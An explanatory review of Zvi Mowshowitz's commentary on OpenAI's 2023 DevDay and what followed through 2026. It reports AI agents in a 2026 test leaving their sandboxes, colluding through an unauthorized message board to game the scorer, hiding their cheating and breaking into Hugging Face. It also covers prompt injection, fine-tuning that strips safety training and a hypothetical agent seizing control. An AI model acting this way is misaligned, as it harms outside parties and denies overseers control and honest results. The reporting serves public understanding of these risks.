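# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's first developer conference, November 2023

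## What did OpenAI announce, and what kind of review did Mowshowitz write?

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, held its first developer conference, DevDay, in San Francisco on 6 November 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented a cheaper version of GPT-4, the company's best language model, and new tools for building products on it. On 9 November Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went through the announcements one by one in *On OpenAI Dev Day* (2023). Most of the review is about products. The board of the OpenAI nonprofit fired Altman on 17 November, eight days after the review.

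Reuters (2023) reported that 900 developers attended the event and that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users a year after its launch. Developers use OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the models, and they pay for each request. Much of the day's news was for these developers, but the programmer Simon Willison wrote a year later, in *OpenAI DevDay* (2024), that it had felt more like "a launch-focused product event" than a developer conference. The business analyst Ben Thompson admired the keynote in Stratechery's *The OpenAI Keynote*, partly because OpenAI was releasing products that same day, while Google and Apple tend to promise them for later. Most of what OpenAI announced was released that day, though this was less true of custom GPTs, the product that got the most attention.

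### GPT-4 Turbo and what it cost

OpenAI released the new model, GPT-4 Turbo, as a preview. It was trained on text collected up to April 2023, so it had no information about later events unless someone included it in the request.

Two of the other improvements are measured in tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that OpenAI bills for. A token is about three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. Standard GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which OpenAI's *GPT-4* page still lists. GPT-4 Turbo had a window of 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, which OpenAI described as more than 300 pages. Most of that window is for input, since OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page gives a maximum output of 4,096 tokens. A developer could put in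 a whole book and get back perhaps 3,000 words.

OpenAI told developers that its new model's input tokens cost a third as much as standard GPT-4's, and its output tokens half as much. OpenAI also sold a version of GPT-4 with a context window of about 32,000 tokens at twice the standard price, so the cut was larger compared with that version. The table shows the list prices and the cost of two requests at those prices.

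| | GPT-4, 8K window | GPT-4, 32K window | GPT-4 Turbo, 128K window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 1,000 input tokens | $0.03 | $0.06 | $0.01 |
| Price per 1,000 output tokens | $0.06 | $0.12 | $0.03 |
| 6,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | $0.24 | $0.48 | $0.09 |
| 10,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | does not fit | $0.72 | $0.13 |

The larger request, which might be a 7,500-word report and a question about it, would cost $0.13 on GPT-4 Turbo, with $0.10 for the input and $0.03 for the output. The report does not fit into the standard GPT-4 window, so the alternative was the 32K model at $0.72, more than five times the new price. At standard GPT-4 prices, the same request would have cost $0.36, with $0.30 for the input and $0.06 for the output.

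Requests that did fit the standard window became between half and two thirds cheaper, depending on the mix of input and output. The saving was close to two thirds for summarizing a long document, which is nearly all input, and about half for writing a long text from a short instruction, which is nearly all output. In the review, Mowshowitz simplified this to OpenAI cutting the price in half, which is the low end of that range.

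Filling the new context window was still not cheap. A question about a 120,000-token book cost $1.20 for the input alone. A second question cost another $1.20, because an ordinary API request did not retain anything from the previous one and the developer had to send everything again.

### Function calling and the Assistants API

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot look up a flight or switch anything off. Function calling, which OpenAI had introduced some months before DevDay, lets a model request such actions from outside software. The developer sends the model the user's message and a description of the functions the software can perform. If one of them suits the message, the model produces a request in JSON, a structured data format, that names the function and fills in its details. The developer's software carries out the request and can return the result to the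 model, which then writes a reply for the user.

OpenAI's example was a driver who asks a car to open the window and turn off the air conditioning. Previously, that could take several exchanges between the car's software and the model. After DevDay, the model could return both requests in one message, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 Turbo was also more likely to fill in the details correctly. A new setting, JSON mode, ensured that the output was valid JSON, but not that its contents were correct.

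The Assistants API combined function calling with several tasks that developers had been handling themselves. OpenAI defines an assistant as a model with standing instructions and a set of tools. The biggest change was that OpenAI would now store the conversation in a "thread" of any length. Developers add each new message to the thread, and OpenAI handles fitting a long history into the context window.

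File search, which OpenAI then called Retrieval, let a model answer questions about a company's documents. Developers normally had to build this themselves by cutting the documents into pieces and converting each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, their program then found the pieces whose embeddings were closest to the question's and added them to the request. With the Assistants API, developers could upload the files and leave the rest to OpenAI. The third tool, Code Interpreter, let the assistant write Python programs and run them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The assistant could try a calculation, look at the result and try again.

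OpenAI suggested a vacation planner as one use, which illustrates how the parts could fit together. A customer might ask for a week in Portugal under a certain budget. The assistant would search the travel company's brochures, add up the costs in Python and call the company's booking function. If the customer came back the next day, the thread would still contain the conversation. OpenAI presented the product as a first step towards "agent-like experiences". An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting without approval of each step.

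OpenAI also announced that GPT-4 Turbo could take images as input. Developers could generate pictures with the image model DALL·E 3, from $0.04 each, and turn text into speech in six preset voices. OpenAI opened an experimental programme for fine-tuning GPT-4, which means training the finished model further on a customer's own examples, but warned that early results showed smaller gains than with the older GPT-3.5. For organizations with billions of tokens of their own data, it offered to train a custom model outright, which it described as expensive.

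### Custom GPTs

Custom GPTs offered similar features to people who do not write code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) describes them as versions of ChatGPT that combine instructions, extra knowledge and a choice of skills such as web search or image generation. A user makes one by describing in conversation what it should do. OpenAI simply called them "GPTs", a name Mowshowitz found horrible and begged the company to fix.

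A custom GPT adds a saved set of text and tools around the existing model, which is much lighter than fine-tuning, where the model itself changes. OpenAI said the idea came from heavy users, who already kept lists of careful prompts and pasted them into ChatGPT by hand. Altman demonstrated a GPT of this kind, a mentor for startup founders that pressed them on why they were not growing faster. Developers could also add "actions", which connect a custom GPT to outside services such as a database, an email inbox or a shop.

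OpenAI also promised to open a store before the end of November, with searchable listings and leaderboards, and to pay creators in the following months according to how many people used their work.

The schedule slipped almost at once. Paying subscribers were supposed to get custom GPTs first. On 8 November, Altman wrote that use of the new features was far above expectations and that the general launch, planned for Monday, still had not happened. VentureBeat took this to mean Monday 13 November, but Altman's wording seems to refer to a past date and better fits 6 November, the day of the conference. High demand was only part of the trouble that week. The Decoder (2023) reproduced a notice of 8 November in which OpenAI attributed its outages to traffic that looked like a denial-of-service attack, a deliberate flood of requests.

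OpenAI then launched custom GPTs for all subscribers, as Search Engine Journal's *Custom GPTs Now Available For All ChatGPT Plus, Enterprise Subscribers* reported. About a week after DevDay, Altman paused new sign-ups for ChatGPT Plus, the paid subscription, and Gizmodo quoted him saying that a surge in demand had exceeded the company's capacity. The store did not open until about two months after the conference. By then users had made more than 3 million custom GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*.

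### The reviewer and the review

In a February 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, the host introduces Mowshowitz as a former trader and a member of the Hall of Fame of the card game Magic: The Gathering, who wrote digests of Covid research during the pandemic before doing the same for AI. His newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, includes a long AI update every week. The update begins with what he calls mundane utility, meaning what the models are good for in daily life, and also covers the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which he takes very seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI above a certain level of capability could quickly build still more capable ones, and that "all the humans would die" in almost all the ways this might go.

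In his newsletter, Mowshowitz regularly writes both as a customer who wants better products and as someone who fears where they lead. He was still doing so in 2026, when *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduced him as the nearest thing the field has to a running chronicle, with more than five long posts a week.

Mowshowitz split the DevDay review off from his weekly update. That week's edition, AI #37, briefly summarized the conference and directed readers to the separate post as their "top priority".

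The review is a running commentary. Mowshowitz pasted in nearly all of OpenAI's announcement for developers and responded passage by passage, sometimes in a few words and sometimes in a paragraph. Much of the text is therefore OpenAI's, and a reader who skims can easily mistake a line of the company's marketing for his opinion. The review also includes a sentence, since deleted from the announcement, saying that software using GPT-3.5 Turbo would move to the new version automatically on 11 December. Mowshowitz guessed that some academics would grumble about losing the old version. OpenAI later dropped the plan.

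Mowshowitz changed the order of OpenAI's announcement, which presents the Assistants API before the image and speech features. He skipped ahead to cover "all the incremental stuff first", taking the new model, images, voices and fine-tuning together before turning to the Assistants API and custom GPTs. This order reflects a judgement, because it separates improvements to a familiar product, which he could welcome without much worry, from tools that might lead to agents. Most of his remarks on danger are in the part about those tools.

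After discussing custom GPTs, Mowshowitz moves from commenting on OpenAI's text to collecting other people's reactions, from developers' posts on Twitter to Thompson's verdict on the keynote. This part shows his haste more. Citing the presentation, he wrote that OpenAI seemed to be promising "ChatGPT users" protection if someone sued them over copyright. OpenAI's written terms were narrower, covering the developer platform and ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, but not ordinary subscribers. According to his newsletter's description, he writes quickly, does not fully check every fact, and often corrects posts after publication.

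Three days after the launch, he also had little to test. He did not yet have access to custom GPTs, though he wrote that he looked forward to building some. He had not used function calling, because he was not connecting GPT-4 to outside software. He relied on the reports of people with earlier access, chiefly Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had built several custom GPTs, and Greg Kamradt, a developer who had tested how well GPT-4 Turbo could find a fact in a very long text. The only new feature he seems to have tried himself was speech. He liked the voices and thought they all sounded oddly alike.

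## What did he think of the products and competition, and was he right?

Mowshowitz thought DevDay's incremental improvements mattered more in the short term than custom GPTs, a point he repeated near the end of the review. He called both the newer knowledge and the lower price "a big game".

### Price, speed and the lead over Claude 2

A week earlier, Mowshowitz had discussed a chart on which GPT-4 looked slow and expensive, leaving room for competitors. To him, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to close that gap, and he told competitors, "Back to work, everyone." Its context window was also larger than that of Anthropic's Claude 2, which could take in 100,000 tokens.

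Speed was the weakest part of this case. Mowshowitz listed faster responses among the gains, but Ben Thompson reported in Stratechery that Altman had told the audience lower prices came first and speed would follow. Thompson agreed with that order because developers needed to experiment more than to optimize. He also thought rivals might struggle to match the price, because Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, ran the same large model in its own products and could therefore afford to build and tune its data centres ahead of demand.

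OpenAI's lead in context length lasted about two weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 2.1, with a 200,000-token window, on 21 November 2023. Google followed in early 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the first million-token window, according to Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications. OpenAI did not offer a million tokens until GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Mowshowitz was right that DevDay would put rivals under pressure, but they responded quickly. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the best downloadable models some months behind.

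### How reliable was the long context window?

A model that can accept a whole book may not use all of it. Greg Kamradt tested this within days of the launch, using what researchers call a needle-in-a-haystack test, and Mowshowitz included the results in his review. The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well* describes the method. Kamradt gave the model a long text of essays by the investor Paul Graham and inserted one unrelated sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day. He then asked a question that only this sentence answered, and had another instance of GPT-4 grade the reply. He varied the position of the sentence and the length of the text, using 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, as the chart in *LLM Context Length Testing* shows.

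Recall got worse above 73,000 tokens. Weak results tended to occur when the sentence to be found was between 7% and 50% of the way through the text. When the sentence was at the very beginning, the model found it at every length. Kamradt advised developers not to assume that the model would find a given fact, and to send it less text where they could. Mowshowitz concluded that users should stay below about 73,000 tokens in practice, but he was glad that the hard limit was higher.

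The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because The Decoder noted that neither Kamradt's test nor two similar ones were statistically significant. In one of these, Shawn Wang also found that recall was best at the start of a document and then fell sharply. In the other, Jerry Liu used documents of at least 250,000 tokens, more than GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 2 could hold at once. Both models had trouble, though GPT-4 Turbo did clearly better. In *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum then repeated Kamradt's test with the same sentence and the same author's essays, at lengths from 60,000 to 120,000 tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo found the sentence every time.

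These results are hard to reconcile, and the 73,000-token threshold may depend heavily on the details of Kamradt's set-up. The general pattern has better support, because researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the company Samaya AI had shown in July 2023 that language models tend to miss information in the middle of long inputs.

Later models found the needle almost every time, but the test is easy. Chroma describes it as simple lexical retrieval, meaning that a model can pass by matching words in the question to words in the text. Summarizing a long report or carrying out a long task requires more. In one harder test, the model must reproduce its answer to one of several nearly identical requests hidden in a long conversation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a version with eight such requests in a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5, released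 only months earlier. Mowshowitz's advice to stay well below the maximum was therefore still sensible two years later, although models could by then handle much more text reliably.

### Custom GPTs or a plain text box?

Mowshowitz expected custom GPTs to matter more over time. Programmers have a rule that if you do a task three times, you should automate it. He thought the threshold might now be two, or even one for anything nontrivial, because building a GPT took little effort. A parent could make a new one for each day's homework. He also wanted someone to try a GPT that taught Japanese by starting in English and gradually mixing in Japanese grammar and vocabulary.

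All this depended on whether GPTs worked well enough, and Ethan Mollick's early trial had mixed results. He uploaded more than 1,000 pages of rules for a very complex game. The GPT worked out how to play and helped set up a character, but it made up a few details and missed others, which Mollick noticed only by checking the rulebooks.

Thompson thought another of Altman's announcements was more important. Users had previously chosen a mode from a menu to browse the web, run code or make an image, but from that day ChatGPT would choose automatically. Thompson argued that consumers value ease of use above accuracy or extra tools, so the best interface was a single text box. Custom GPTs still required the user to know which one to open. For a maths problem, he wanted ChatGPT to call the calculation service Wolfram|Alpha without the user having to open a special GPT. He even thought custom GPTs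 might prove a dead end, since a model that writes code can often make the tool it needs.

Mowshowitz agreed with Thompson about the short term but still predicted "very large value adds" later, even if each person ended up with one to three favourite GPTs. Simon Willison also came to like them more after some use. In *Exploring GPTs* (2023), he recalled that he first saw them as little more than "ChatGPT in a trench coat", with some instructions already filled in, but then noticed that the combined features could produce more interesting results.

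The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024, but most of the GPTs in it attracted almost no users. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a news report on an analysis of more than 36,000 custom GPTs. About 5% had 150 to 500 active users a day, while the vast majority had one or two at most. Five developers told the same reporters that they had fewer users than expected. Siegler blamed this partly on the $20 monthly subscription, but doubted that removing it would help once the novelty wore off. OpenAI later opened GPTs to everyone with an account. In April 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with Codex-powered 'workspace agents' for teams*, they had still not become a key feature of ChatGPT.

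The usage figures are better evidence against the store than against Mowshowitz's prediction. A GPT that a parent built for one child's homework is the kind of use he had in mind, but with a single daily user it would look like a failure in the figures. The figures cannot show how much of this private use there was.

OpenAI kept looking for a better format. In December 2025 it opened a directory of apps that connect ChatGPT to outside services, according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins*. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* presented agents that teams share and that keep working in the cloud while their users are away, calling them "an evolution of GPTs". Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?* reports that the company moved its apps into a new directory of plugins on 9 July 2026. A plugin can combine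 connected apps with "skills", which are reusable instructions for a task. OpenAI was reusing a name from 2023, when ChatGPT already had plugins and Altman presented custom GPTs as their improved successor.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that people with personal accounts can no longer create them and that the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. Customers with an approved delay and workspaces that follow FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says that its detailed dates are for Enterprise customers and that other plans may differ. *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados* (França, 2026) explains that when a GPT becomes a plugin, its instructions become skills and its files become reference documents.

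Thompson's forecast for custom GPTs as a product was better than Mowshowitz's. Mowshowitz was partly right about their components, though, since OpenAI has kept the saved instructions, the files and the connections to other services.

### The missing GPT that would choose among GPTs

Mowshowitz also noticed that nobody could make a GPT that automatically called the most suitable of several others. Such a GPT could have reconciled his view with Thompson's, because users could have kept the plain text box and still used specialized GPTs through it.

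OpenAI later let people type @ to bring a GPT into an ordinary conversation, but they still had to choose the GPT themselves. Plugins come much closer to what he wanted. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically uses an installed plugin when it is relevant to the request, so the user only has to choose which plugins to install.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, automated a different choice: which model to use. At DevDay Altman had declared the "extremely annoying" model menu gone, but it came back as OpenAI released more models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The router chooses based on the conversation's complexity, the tools needed and whether the user has asked for careful thought. OpenAI trained it partly on cases where users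 switched models themselves.

GPT-5's launch went badly, and Goldman (2025) focused on the router in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Mowshowitz listed "a broken router" among the launch's problems in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. In *GPT-5s Are Alive* he noted that it was often unclear whether people were reacting to GPT-5, its router or its reasoning model. Any system that hides its choice of model has this drawback, because users cannot tell which part caused a bad answer. OpenAI soon restored some manual control, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes the settings.

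Altman said that the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI still withdrew it in December 2025 for free users and those on the cheapest subscription. Reasoning models could take minutes to answer, which a source familiar with the matter said had reduced the number of daily users. The models also cost OpenAI more to run. Mowshowitz had treated automatic selection as a missing convenience, but in practice people were often unwilling to wait for the model that gave the best answer.

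### Would OpenAI kill start-ups?

Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to kill "a bunch of start-ups", much as Microsoft had done by building other companies' features into Windows. He approved because he thought the new way was better for everyone and the founders should have planned ahead.

His main example was a developer called Brotzky, who had just removed products from two start-ups, Pinecone and LangChain, after trying the Assistants API. Pinecone sells a vector database for storing and searching embeddings. LangChain makes software for connecting language models to documents and tools. Brotzky reported lower monthly fees and simpler code, but added that the company had simple needs, relied heavily on files and did not yet use agents. Another developer, Sam Hogan, needed fewer than 30 lines of code to build a chatbot that answered questions about an entire website.

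Customers with more complicated needs still had reasons to use the start-ups. The Decoder considered vector databases more accurate and cheaper than a long context window for finding specific facts. At GPT-4 Turbo's prices, sending the 3,000 most relevant tokens of a book cost $0.03 per question, while sending all 120,000 cost $1.20.

Both companies survived. LangChain raised $125 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, but Pinecone had a harder time. The Information reported in 2025 that Pinecone was considering a sale, and that September its founder, Edo Liberty, stepped down as chief executive to become chief scientist. By then many established databases also offered vector search, so OpenAI was only one of Pinecone's competitors.

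Mowshowitz was right that OpenAI would take over some of the start-ups' simpler work. His claim that this was better for everyone is more doubtful. Brotzky saved money but became more dependent on a single supplier. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Assistants API a year later.

### Could the copyright shield have destroyed OpenAI?

At DevDay, OpenAI promised to defend customers against copyright claims and pay the costs. Mowshowitz thought this was a great idea unless it destroyed the company. He called it "a very SBF-style moment", after Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury had convicted of fraud a week earlier. Bankman-Fried was known for accepting bets that looked good on average but carried some chance of ruin.

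The risk he had in mind is real for any insurer. Ordinary claims arrive separately, and a large company can pay them. But if a court ruled that a model's normal output infringed copyright, many customers could face claims at once.

The promise was also narrower than he thought. It left out ordinary ChatGPT subscribers and applied only to "generally available features", so at first it probably did not cover GPT-4 Turbo, which was a preview, or the Assistants API, which was in beta. Nor was it unusual, as Microsoft and Google had made similar promises to business customers that autumn.

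The shield has not destroyed OpenAI, and there is little sign that it came close, though OpenAI does not appear to have published what it has cost. Authors and publishers have mostly sued the AI companies themselves, including in the largest copyright cases. Companies face such claims whether or not they have promised to defend their customers. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

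### The "1000x improvement"

The developer McKay Wrigley called DevDay "a 1000x improvement", after first typing 100x. Wrigley admitted such numbers could not be measured and said 1000x conveyed the feeling better. Mowshowitz replied that he had given up on words meaning anything, but had hoped for better from "the sacred trust that is numbers".

Mowshowitz looked for a sense in which Wrigley might be right. In the technology business, "ten times better" often means good enough to displace an established product, even if the new one is not ten times as useful. He was willing to grant DevDay one factor of ten in that sense, and maybe two. Reaching 1,000 would take three such disruptions in a row, and he did not think DevDay amounted to that. He also objected to multiplying the factors at all, because each described a competitive advantage rather than an amount of usefulness.

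According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 Turbo's context window was 16 times as large as standard GPT-4's, and its input tokens cost a third as much. Multiplying the two gives a "48x improvement", but a customer who sends one-page questions gains nothing from the larger window and saves at most two thirds of the bill.

Mowshowitz was similarly wary of a claim by Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, that more had happened in the past year of AI than in the previous ten. Paul Graham had shared the remark as especially credible because Wang ran an AI company. Mowshowitz answered that someone running an AI company could still engage in hype. He allowed one exception on the 1000x claim, if the new agents worked far better than anyone expected.

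## What did he say about agents and danger, and what happened afterwards?

Mowshowitz attached a warning to this exception. If the new agents did work that well, he wrote, it would not be especially good news, in an "I hope we are not all about to die" kind of way. This is the gravest line in the review, made as an aside in a discussion of hype. The post runs to several thousand words, including quotations, and contains about ten remarks on danger, most of them a sentence or two long.

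He was most uneasy about the tools for building agents. He wondered whether OpenAI, with its Assistants API, had made agents work much better than earlier attempts had. "If you're not a little nervous, that seems like a mistake," he wrote. He called the new image and speech features "normal unscary things". He said that all this infrastructure would be ready when GPT-5 arrived, and would then "suddenly get very interesting".

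Custom GPTs worried him much less. He called Altman's startup mentor a configuration of a language model rather than an agent, and said such things were welcome and "don't seem dangerous". His main reservation was privacy, since users who connected a custom GPT to outside services might find that nothing was safe.

Kevin Fischer posted that he liked to imagine the surge in demand after DevDay was GPT coming alive. Mowshowitz replied that this was obviously not happening, and that he did not like to imagine it "because I like remaining alive". When Alexandr Wang posted that everybody was waiting for "the next version of humanity", Mowshowitz suspected that the phrase was tech speak for everyone quite possibly dying, and that it implied this was a good thing.

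He also asked his readers how OpenAI protected fine-tuning against jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers later found that fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety training, sometimes even when the training examples look harmless. OpenAI is now winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs.

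None of these remarks is about GPT-4 Turbo itself. Mowshowitz was more afraid of agents that worked well, but he doubted they would arrive soon.

### Why he doubted that agents would work soon

Mowshowitz had set out his view of agents in April 2023 in *On AutoGPT*. AutoGPT was a program by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards that turned GPT-4 into a simple agent without changing the model. The user gave the program a goal, and GPT-4 listed the tasks needed to reach it, ranked them and started on the first, using tools such as a web browser. The program stored the results outside the model and fed them back, so GPT-4 could correct itself or add new tasks.

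AutoGPT became the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Mowshowitz asked what it had accomplished and answered, "Nothing, absolutely nothing", before conceding that some people found it useful for market research. It tended to get distracted, get stuck in loops and leave work half finished.

He compared its design to nested function calls, in which a program splits a task into smaller ones until it can do each piece directly. Success then depends on how reliably the model does each piece. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. A modestly better model can therefore make a much better agent, which may explain his predictions. He thought agents would stay "severely limited" for the time being and lead to neither major incidents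 nor major accomplishments, but he expected versions built on GPT-5 to be much more robust and "a lot scarier".

Sarah Constantin, whose essay he recommended, was less worried. She argued that a dangerous agent would need both a causal model of the world and goals that stay the same when its way of understanding the world changes. She expected neither in the 2020s, and thought the financial incentives to solve these problems were weak. Mowshowitz was confident she was wrong about the incentives. He thought a real agent would be so valuable that people would keep trying, and that years of tinkering by the whole internet would probably be enough.

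Even so, he was glad that people were building weak agents. If someone was eventually going to turn language models into agents, he preferred that they start while the models were still harmless. Otherwise a very capable model might become an agent all at once, a danger he called an "agent overhang". Gradual progress would give people warnings and time to correct their errors.

By that reasoning the Assistants API was welcome, because it would let many more developers discover the ways weak agents fail. His remark about GPT-5 points to a risk that the April argument leaves out. When developers have already connected tools to email, files and payments, a new model can become a capable agent sooner, which leaves less time to react to any warning.

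By November, Mowshowitz wrote, the excitement about agents had died off, and everyone seemed to despair of making them work with the current models. Charles Frye feared that custom GPTs would worsen the technology's reputation for demos that come to nothing. "Agents are where claims of utility go to die," Mowshowitz wrote, and he expected "much death to continue" even if some started working.

### Mollick's warning about connected GPTs

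The review's most explicit warning about misuse comes from Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz quoted at length. In *Almost an agent*, published in One Useful Thing, Mollick wrote that GPTs were "a precursor of the next wave of AI" because they could connect to services such as email and shopping sites. He added that malicious use would become more likely as AI systems gained more connections and acted more autonomously. Mowshowitz commented only on another part of the passage, Mollick's test with the game rules, warning that a GPT's mistakes are often silent and that readers should not assume it would absorb details properly.

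Elsewhere in the essay, Mollick explained that language models are "incredibly gullible", so a smooth talker might get a discount from an AI customer service agent by claiming a secret government clearance. He also doubted that real agents existed yet. One of his own GPTs could analyse a dataset and draft an academic paper, but he had to step in several times, and once it would not continue until he encouraged it.

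*On AutoGPT* contains a related warning about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Mowshowitz predicted that people who gave an agent free internet access or let it read their email would probably regret it.

### From the Assistants API to Dots

The Assistants API did not make agents work. In March 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *New tools for building agents* that customers found it hard to turn its models into agents they could rely on in a product. It introduced the Responses API as the successor and said it planned to retire the Assistants API in 2026. The Responses API was simpler to use because it could return the result of a single request directly. With the Assistants API, a developer's program had to keep checking whether the assistant had finished, which Brotzky had complained about in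 2023. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that the Assistants API shut down on 26 August 2026, less than three years after DevDay.

OpenAI also gave developers a model that could operate a computer by generating mouse movements and keystrokes. It completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, compared with 22% for the previous best system and 72.4% for people. OpenAI called it "not yet highly reliable" for this kind of work and recommended human oversight.

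When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, plenty of infrastructure was already in place, as Mowshowitz had predicted, but OpenAI planned to build on newer tools than the ones he had reviewed. Hundreds of thousands of developers had already used the Responses API, according to OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API*. Less than three weeks after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI told developers in an email, which a customer posted in *Deprecation Notice*, that it would not add support for new models to the Assistants API.

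Agents did not suddenly take off either. Willison noted that at that year's DevDay, two months after GPT-5, Altman admitted very few agents had successfully shipped, despite the excitement. In April 2023, Mowshowitz had guessed that agents would start to matter economically with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that took long. That guess now looks too early. He had also expected that by the end of 2023 someone would have released agents onto the internet that nobody could shut down, but no well-known case appeared.

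Mowshowitz's coverage of DevDay shrank after the first year. In October 2024 he gave the conference one section of his weekly update, *AI #84*, with the summary "Advanced voice for everyone, if you want it enough."

OpenAI kept replacing its tools. At DevDay 2025 it launched Agent Builder for designing agents, and by June 2026 it had announced that this would also close, on 30 November. OpenAI's release notes for September 2026 describe a new Agents API, in which OpenAI keeps track of the session and condenses long histories. This is close to what the Assistants API had offered with its threads.

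The consumer agents of 2026 are much closer to what Altman suggested in 2023. ChatGPT Work, which Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) covered in July, gathers information from a user's apps and files and produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations. At DevDay on 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents that look for useful things to do without being asked. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television the user recently bought goes on sale for $300 less. The Dot detects the price drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

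Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried a Dot before the launch and found it highly capable. It turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped fill in an insurance form after finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). AutoGPT tended to leave tasks like this last one half finished, because they involve several sources and many chances to go wrong.

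### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, and Greenblatt (2026) summarized the main findings under the same title.

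The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each in its own sandbox. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them helped each other cheat through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents more often wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it, than to steal the test's solutions. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had given stealing the solutions as the motive. The agents tried to disguise their cheating, but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

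Mowshowitz's warning was strictly about the agents of DevDay 2023, which never worked far better than expected. The agents of 2026 did work well, and hundreds of them attacked another company without being told to. He had predicted in *On AutoGPT* that people would push agents to "prioritize accomplishing their goals and care less about morality or damage". In July the agents behaved much like that without anyone asking them to.

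The incident was still very far from a threat to human survival, and the agents' main aim was to do well on a test. That is not entirely reassuring, because Mowshowitz's argument never required an agent to want anything sinister. One of his examples in April 2023 was an agent told to deliver coffee at 8 every morning, as reliably as possible and no matter what. He feared that a sufficiently capable agent might find that taking control was the surest way to meet even that goal. The break-in supports his claim that an agent with an ordinary goal may do harm to reach it, but it is much weaker evidence that a more capable agent might take control.

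Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked or how far the intrusion went, and nearly all of its data came from a single week. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wanted independent researchers to examine how training gives rise to such motives. The warning came while the damage was still limited, which is roughly the benefit Mowshowitz had hoped for from building agents early.

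### Mostly ordinary benefits?

A reader could reasonably draw a calmer conclusion from these three years, that agents are useful software with faults companies can find and fix, and that the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of internal testing rather than of a product. Most people's experience of agents is nothing like that incident. Companies that tested ChatGPT Work, including Nvidia and Virgin Atlantic, used it to review sales leads, compare airline passengers' experiences and prepare for events, according to SiliconANGLE. Employers can restrict which tools the agent can access and decide in advance which sensitive actions it may take. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, wrote that users had generally received Dots well, and that purchases through ChatGPT need the user's approval.

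This fairly describes what most customers have seen so far, and it counts against Mowshowitz's prediction that people who let agents read their email would probably regret it. But the evidence from Dots is limited, because they have existed for little more than two months and OpenAI offered them mainly on its more expensive plans until 2 December 2026.

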